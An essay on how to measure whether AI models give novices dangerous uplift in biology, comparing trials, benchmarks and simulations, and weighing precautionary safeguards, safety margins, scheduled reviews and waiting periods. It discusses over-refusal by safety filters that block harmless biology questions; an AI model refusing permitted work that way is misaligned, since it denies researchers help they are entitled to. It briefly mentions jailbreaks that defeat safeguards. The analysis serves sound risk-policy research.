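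A stronger test would be to publish a simulation's predictions before the next trial's results are known. The predictions should cover both arms, since a simulation could get the difference right by overestimating both success rates by the same amount. They should also be more accurate than the superforecasters' predictions for the first trial, or the simulation will have added little.

Even a simulation that passed this test would predict only the parts of the work it covered. It might show that a new model gives better plans to people who ask vague questions, but it couldn't show whether those people would keep their cells alive. For now, simulated novices seem most useful for choosing which models and tasks to study with people first.

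### What would make a benchmark a valid stand-in

Tests without human participants take a few weeks at most. In a pre-release evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, for example, METR (2026) had access to the model for 10 business days and tested it on five tasks. Using results like these in place of an uplift study means assuming that higher scores predict that people can do more with the model.

Medical researchers face the same question with surrogate endpoints, quick measurements used in place of outcomes that take years to observe. Blood pressure is a good stand-in for stroke risk, because treatments that lower it have repeatedly reduced strokes in trials. Irregular heartbeats after a heart attack turned out to be a bad stand-in for the risk of death. Patients with more of them were more likely to die, so doctors prescribed drugs to suppress them. In the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial of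 the late 1980s, two of these drugs suppressed the irregular beats but more than doubled the death rate.

So it isn't enough that the stand-in and the outcome go together in individual patients. A treatment's effect on the stand-in must predict its effect on the outcome, and researchers can establish this only across several trials. The equivalent for AI would be

change in uplift = a + b × change in benchmark score + error

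Each data point requires two models that were scored on the same benchmark and whose uplift was measured on the same task with similar people. If b is clearly positive and the errors are small, researchers can use a new model's score to predict its uplift. If the errors are large, a model could score much higher than its predecessor and help people no more, or score slightly higher and help them much more.

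The main biology studies have produced no usable pairs. Active Site's trial and the computer-based study each let participants use several models in one arm, so neither measured the models' uplift separately. RAND tested two models but didn't name them, and Amazon tested only one. Programming has at least seven pairs, one from METR's pilot and six from Hua, who also cites a study that gave people models of different sizes. But METR measured speed and Hua measured merge rates, so the seven pairs can't be used in the same equation. The merge rates in Hua's study also had little room to improve.

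Regular trials would build this evidence slowly. Suppose they produced six pairs of scores and uplifts a year. Even if the first six pairs had a strong correlation of 0.8, the 95% interval would run from about 0 to 0.98. After three years and 18 pairs with the same correlation, it would run from 0.53 to 0.92. These intervals are too narrow, because models tested in the same trial share a control arm and each uplift estimate has its own error.

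There are clear signs that scores and useful work can diverge. METR's *Notes* page reports a March 2026 finding that project maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the changes AI agents wrote that passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark. Maintainer approval is a stricter standard than the one in Hua's data, where most programmers approved their own changes.

In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Kelly Hong of Epoch AI (2026) tested six models on real tasks from the organization's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, although two have the highest scores on the ECI. A top score on an index therefore doesn't show how well a model will do a job. The models may still be useful to an employee, who can correct their mistakes and do the parts the models can't.

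### Time, cost and weaknesses

The table compares the quicker designs with the wet-lab trial. The cost of the fixed-task study is an estimate for 40 people at $150 an hour. The times for small studies and simulations assume that the tasks and grading are already prepared.

| Design | Time | Cost | Models compared | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wet-lab trial | Almost 8 months from first session to publication | $1.9 million | Several, combined in one arm | Slow, and able to detect only large effects |
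| Two models on one fixed task | 8 hours per person; METR's pilot appeared almost 6 months after Fable 5 | About $48,000, plus staff and computing | Two | The task may not represent other work |
| Computer-based biology tasks | Two months for the written tasks; publication 9 months after Claude Opus 4 | Not published | Several, combined in one group | Leaves out practical skill |
| Small study for each release | About a week | $10,000 to $30,000 per model | One new model per round | Misses moderate changes in success rates |
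| Natural experiment or staggered launch | Weeks | Mostly analysts' time | Usually two | Existing records may not contain the outcome that matters |
| Simulated novices | Hours or days | Computing and grading | Many | May not behave like real novices |
| Benchmark | Hours to two weeks | Cheap to rerun, but $0.4 million and $2.9 million to create two leading biology benchmarks | Many | No established link between scores and uplift |

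## Deciding before the evidence arrives

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, a month before the first session of Active Site's wet-lab trial. Participants used Opus 4, but the results came out almost nine months after its release. By then, Anthropic had released three newer versions of Opus.

A developer that finishes a model before its uplift study is done can add safeguards that may prove unnecessary, act on test scores below the level it considers dangerous, review all its models on fixed dates, or slow down. Governments can require any of these measures.

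### Safeguards when danger cannot be ruled out

Anthropic gave Opus 4 stronger protections, known as AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), and wrote in its announcement that it had not determined whether the model needed them. Its policy at the time required these protections for any model that had reached a capability threshold or that the company had not yet shown to be far enough below one. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, explained in TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* that Anthropic could not rule out the model helping a novice terrorist make a far more destructive weapon. He preferred to err on the side of caution, and Anthropic could lower the protections if further tests showed that the model didn't need them.

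Part of the evidence came from a small uplift trial. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) compares seven AI developers and lists only Anthropic as having such a trial. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring biological weapons. The control group had basic internet resources, and the other group also had Claude without its safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans with a detailed rubric.

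*Claude 4*, an online primer on the model, reports that the control group scored 25% and the group with Opus 4 scored 63%, each with a margin of error of 13 percentage points. The second score was 2.53 times the first, below Anthropic's limit of 2.8 for acceptable risk.

The trial was too small to show whether the model exceeded the limit of 2.8. If the control group had scored 20%, well within the margin of error, the same 63% would have been 3.15 times the control score. If we treat the margins as 95% intervals, the true ratio could have been anywhere from about 1.4 to 4.4, and with no other information, the chance that it exceeded the limit was roughly one in three.

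It is also unclear what the limit means in practice. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?* (Ho and Berg, 2025) examines whether tests like those behind the Opus 4 decision show what an amateur could really do. Writing a plan over two days involves no laboratory work, so even a precise ratio would not have answered that question.

The best argument for adding safeguards anyway is that a one-in-three chance of serious danger is high. Let p be the chance that a model is past the threshold, H the expected harm that safeguards would prevent during the wait if it is, and C the cost of the safeguards over the same period. Adding them is worthwhile if

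p × H > C

If p is one third and C is $10 million, the safeguards pay off when H is more than $30 million. For an outbreak that would do $1 trillion in damage, the safeguards would only need to lower its probability by more than 3 in 100,000.

But the possible damage is so large that the same calculation could justify filters on almost any model. That depends on C, which includes the legitimate work that filters block. Suppose a model receives a million biology questions, ten of them from would-be attackers. A filter that blocks 99% of dangerous questions and 1% of the others would block about ten dangerous questions and 10,000 harmless ones.

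Some of these refusals may be avoidable. In SecureBio's tests, Claude Opus 5.5 began answering many more harmless and borderline biology questions within a week, while still refusing nearly all the hazardous ones. The extra refusals had therefore added little protection. Most users ask fewer borderline questions, but the biologists who ask them often have the most to gain from a model.

Anthropic has accepted a similar tradeoff in cybersecurity. Its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 describes a temporarily wider margin against jailbreaks (prompts designed to defeat safeguards) while the company works on getting its filters to block fewer harmless requests.

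Developers can make safeguards less of an obstacle to legitimate work by exempting users they have vetted. Anthropic lets organizations working in biomedical research or cybersecurity apply for Claude Mythos 5.2, which is the same model as Fable 5.2 without some of the safeguards. This probably works better for established laboratories than for students or independent researchers.

A developer can choose this option only if the safeguards already exist. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes how the company began preparing them while its best model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not need them. If Anthropic had started after seeing the Opus 4 trial results, it would have had to delay the model or release it with weaker protection.

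Precautionary safeguards can also outlast the uncertainty that justified them, because a developer that has already added them has less reason to pay for a better study. A developer could guard against this by stating in advance which study result would lead it to relax the safeguards.

### Acting at a lower score

Adding safeguards when danger seems close still leaves open how close is too close. A safety margin answers this with a number. The developer acts when a model's score comes within the growth it expects before the next uplift result:

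margin = points gained per year × months until the next result ÷ 12

If a trial runs twice a year and takes three months to publish, a developer whose model just misses one would wait nine months for the next results. That wait requires a margin of about 10 ECI points if scores rise by 14 points a year, or about 14 points if they rise by 19. The table gives the margins for other waits.

| Wait for the next result | Margin at 14 points a year | Margin at 19 points a year |
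|---|---|---|
| 3 months: a fast trial that starts on release day | 3.5 | 4.8 |
| 8 months: a trial as slow as the wet-lab trial that starts on release day | 9.3 | 12.7 |
| 9 months: the model just misses a fast twice-yearly trial | 10.5 | 14.3 |
| 14 months: the model just misses a slow twice-yearly trial | 16.3 | 22.2 |

Faster trials provide newer evidence and let developers use smaller safety margins, so models that turn out to be safe face fewer restrictions.

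Suppose a developer had decided that danger begins at a score of 174, which Claude Fable 5.2 reached in November 2026. The developer would have acted at 163.5 with the smaller nine-month margin, and at about 160 with the larger one. Claude Fable 5, released that June, scored 162.5, which would have called for action under the larger margin but not the smaller one. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 only five months later, with a score 11.5 points higher. Both scores are uncertain by about 3 points, but a margin meant to last nine months could still run out much sooner.

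A cautious developer would therefore plan for faster growth than it expects. For a model released at the same time as Fable 5.2, the top of Epoch AI's 90% interval is about 6 points above the central forecast. Adding those 6 points to the 10.5 gives a margin of 16 or 17 points. If the forecast was sound, there is roughly a one-in-20 chance that growth would exceed that margin.

The bigger difficulty is choosing the threshold itself, the 174. Nobody knows the ECI score, or the equivalent score on a biology benchmark, at which novices start to get dangerous help. If the threshold is wrong, a margin that allows for the delay in evidence won't correct it.

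Developers could instead apply a margin to uplift itself. If the ratio in Anthropic's planning trial doubled every year, a model would need a ratio below about 1.7 to remain under the limit of 2.8 nine months later. Opus 4's ratio was 2.53, far above 1.7. But the doubling is only an assumption, and a trial with such wide margins of error could hardly distinguish 1.7 from 2.8.

Anthropic has tried a similar margin. An early version of its policy called for a buffer large enough to cover a sixfold increase in training scale. In October 2024, Anthropic reported that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish the buffer, and that it could not confidently predict one with its methods. It had relied on observations and rough predictions instead, and considered the risk minimal because abilities were then improving fairly smoothly with scale.

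Even a rough margin is useful because a developer can write it down before anyone knows which model will trigger it. Managers then can't easily decide, as a launch date approaches, that a worrying score is too low to act on. But a margin also causes false alarms. A margin of 14 points covers almost nine months of progress at the recent rate, so if the threshold was right, users would have stricter filters for most of a year before they were needed.

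### Reviewing every model on a calendar

A developer that reviews each model just before release does so when it has the least evidence and is under the most commercial pressure. It could instead review all its models together on fixed dates. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since 8 July, commits the company to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months, separately from model releases.

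Each report covers every model that is publicly available on a coverage date no more than 30 days before publication. It also covers models that only Anthropic's staff can use if they pose significantly greater risks of dangerous misalignment or automated research than the models in earlier reports. If reports are six months apart, the coverage date could be seven months old by the time the next one appears. Anthropic has recently released a flagship model about every 50 days, and at that pace three or four would come out between reports.

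In between, Anthropic publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model that is significantly more capable than any model whose risks it has already analyzed publicly. It also publishes one within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. The rule for internal models doesn't cover biological misuse, presumably because outsiders can't use an internal model unless they steal it.

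Anthropic decides what counts as "significantly more capable". A series of modest upgrades might never qualify individually, although each new analysis would at least reset the comparison. An outside body could apply the rule more consistently, or Anthropic could replace the phrase with a number, such as a rise of 5 ECI points.

The policy gives outside reviewers 30 days to comment on a Risk Report but requires a review in only two cases. One is when the report covers a model past Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research and the public version omits information readers would need to judge the risk. The other is when the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, asks for a review. A report about biological risk alone could therefore be published without outside review.

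The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, from July 2025, combines the two approaches. Developers that sign it report on a model's risks before releasing it in the EU, then update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with exceptions such as when a model has not changed. Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from 2024, also used a calendar in part. The company aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective computing power and every three months of further training. OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework instead ties assessments to new models and significant changes in how people can use them.

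Fixed dates suit uplift research because teams can plan trials around them. A team that needs three months from first session to publication could start in October and April and have results ready for reports in February and August. A regular review also gives developers a reason to reassess models already in use, which may have become more dangerous as people learned to use them or found ways around their filters.

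The interval between tests is a compromise between careful work and early detection. An earlier Anthropic rule required tests every three months, and the company finished one round three days late because its staff wanted more time to get the best performance out of the models. It then lengthened the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. This probably improved the tests, but a dangerous change could go unnoticed for twice as long.

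Developers can also change their policies faster than studies produce evidence. Anthropic published five versions of its policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026, a shorter period than the wet-lab trial took from first session to publication. Anyone relying on one of these commitments should check which version was in force.

### Slowing the clock

If studies can't keep up with releases, developers could also slow progress. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI abilities should advance slowly enough for risk prevention to keep up. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) outlines possible legislation, including risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators working inside AI companies. Amodei still opposes a general pause, which he considers infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build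 powerful AI first.

The outline also contains a waiting period, initially perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a developer could not use a significantly more capable model to improve the abilities of future models. A government agency could make the period much longer. The aim is to prevent a cycle in which AI systems build their own successors without human understanding or involvement. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment.

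A developer could still sell a new model on the first day of this wait, so people could misuse it before a biology trial finished. The wait would help uplift research by slowing the arrival of later models. If the interval between OpenAI's flagship models grew from 2.2 months to 3, fewer than three new models would come out during an eight-month trial, instead of nearly four. If the wait lowered growth from 19 ECI points a year to 14, the nine-month safety margin would shrink by almost 4 points.

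Several critics think the proposal is too weak. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, supports waiting periods but wants longer ones. He works at the AI Futures Project, which models how AI research might speed up. He estimates that a 60- to 90-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. The 14-day wait would delay them by about two weeks and four weeks, respectively.

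The delays are short because researchers can keep using the previous AI model, a point Gould and Bostock stress in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (2026). Using the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, they estimated that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37 days. Their results roughly agree with Lifland's, but both analyses use the same forecasting model, so neither confirms the other. Lifland also describes his estimates as highly uncertain.

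In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares the situation to driving near the Grand Canyon in thick fog, where the only safe choice is to stop. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that there will be six more generations of Claude between the start of rapid self-improvement and a critical level of ability. Six 14-day waits would add only 84 days, even if all progress stopped during each wait.

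These criticisms mostly concern whether a few months would be enough to make superintelligent AI safe. A few months matter more for uplift studies, because a delay of 126 days is about half the time the wet-lab trial took from first session to publication, and longer than a fast trial would need.

Others doubt that a slowdown would happen. After an earlier call from Anthropic in June, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that there was "zero chance" of one because some competitors would never agree. This objection is stronger against voluntary waits than against a law, although a national law would not bind foreign developers. Lifland thinks the American lead over China is too short for the slowdown he considers necessary, so he favors an international agreement.

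Some also suspect that leading companies want rules that protect them from competitors. In August 2026, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, criticized Amodei's earlier proposals as a DMV for AI, after the American offices that issue driving licenses. According to Fortune (2026), Amodei replied that Anthropic tries to design rules that slow frontier companies and give smaller competitors an advantage. The waiting period seems consistent with that aim, since it would restrict the developer with the most capable new model while others caught up. Licensing and outside testing could favor large companies more, unless smaller ones were exempt.

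### How much testing fits into the time available

A waiting period helps uplift research most if researchers use it to run studies. A 60-day wait would fit the wet-lab trial's eight weeks of sessions, with four days left over. A 90-day wait would leave about a month for grading and analysis, just enough for the main result. In either case, the team would need approved tasks, an available laboratory and recruited participants on the first day.

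Outside evaluators usually have much less time. METR had access to Opus 5.5 for 10 business days, about a quarter of the time needed for eight weeks of laboratory sessions. For Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) also had 10 business days. It relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee, and supplemented this with its own tests.

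| Period | Length | What could fit |
|---|---|---|
| METR's testing of Opus 5.5 | 10 business days | Benchmarks, a two-day planning trial or a comparison of two models on one task |
| Anthropic's voluntary waiting period | 14 days | The same |
| From METR's observations on Mythos 5.2 to its release | 47 days | Several short human studies, but not eight weeks of sessions |
| Proposed waiting period, lower end | 60 days | Eight weeks of sessions, with almost no time for grading |
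| Proposed waiting period, upper end | 90 days | The sessions and a quick analysis |
| The wet-lab trial, from first session to publication | 237 days | The full trial, without its preparation |

Evaluators need harder tasks as well as longer testing windows. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to set a quick upper limit on what the model could do. METR could not set one and concluded that it would need more difficult tasks. Evaluators can develop these before a model arrives, so they need steady funding between releases.

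Some of the time needed is already available before a model's release, as the 47 days in the table show. METR (2026) published its evaluation of Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, the day Anthropic released the model, but the observations dated from 23 September and concerned an early snapshot. METR directed readers to a newer assessment based on much more internal information. METR considered the model a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, though probably still unable to fully automate AI research.

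These evaluations covered AI research, so they would not have shown whether the model could help a novice in biology. But a developer that can give outsiders a snapshot almost seven weeks before release could give one to a team running a short uplift study. The team would have to repeat a few key tests on the final version, because further training might change how much the model helps. It would also need secure access to a version without filters, which developers may be reluctant to provide for a model they have not announced.

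A longer gap before release also has drawbacks. Customers, including people who use the product for medicine or to repair security flaws, have to wait for a better one. The developer's staff may already be using the model, so some risks begin well before public release.

### Reversible releases and open weights

For a closed model, precautionary safeguards and calendar reviews are usually the best combination. The developer can release the model with strong filters while a scheduled trial runs, then tighten or relax the filters at the next review. If the filters were too strict, biologists lose some months of the model's help. A safety margin still helps the developer decide when to start building the safeguards.

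This approach is weaker if a few months of misuse would be intolerable. A developer that thinks its model might let a novice cause a pandemic should either delay the release until a study is finished or give access only to approved users. Amodei's outline would let governments block such releases. Lifland supports this power but expects disputes over how to use it, because no one can yet measure the risks well.

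Open-weight models need a safety margin and a wait before release, because the developer can't tighten restrictions on them afterwards. The margin should also be wider than for a closed model, because it has to cover the years in which users can train the model further and connect it to better tools, a much longer period than the wait for the next trial.

A developer of open-weight models could make waiting for a trial less disruptive by releasing in stages. It would first offer the model on its own servers with filters, run the trial, and publish the weights only if the result was reassuring. With a fast trial, this would take about three months. Users who need to run the model on their own computers, such as hospitals with private records, would have to wait, but others could start at once.

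The best argument against waiting is that an equally capable open model may already be available, in which case one more adds little danger. Anthropic calls this marginal risk analysis. Under its policy, if the argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, Anthropic's board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the Risk Report. The caution makes sense, because every developer can cite other developers' models to justify releasing its own. For open weights, the argument is reasonable only if the earlier model helps novices as much as the new one does, and comparing the two on the same biology tasks could test that within weeks.
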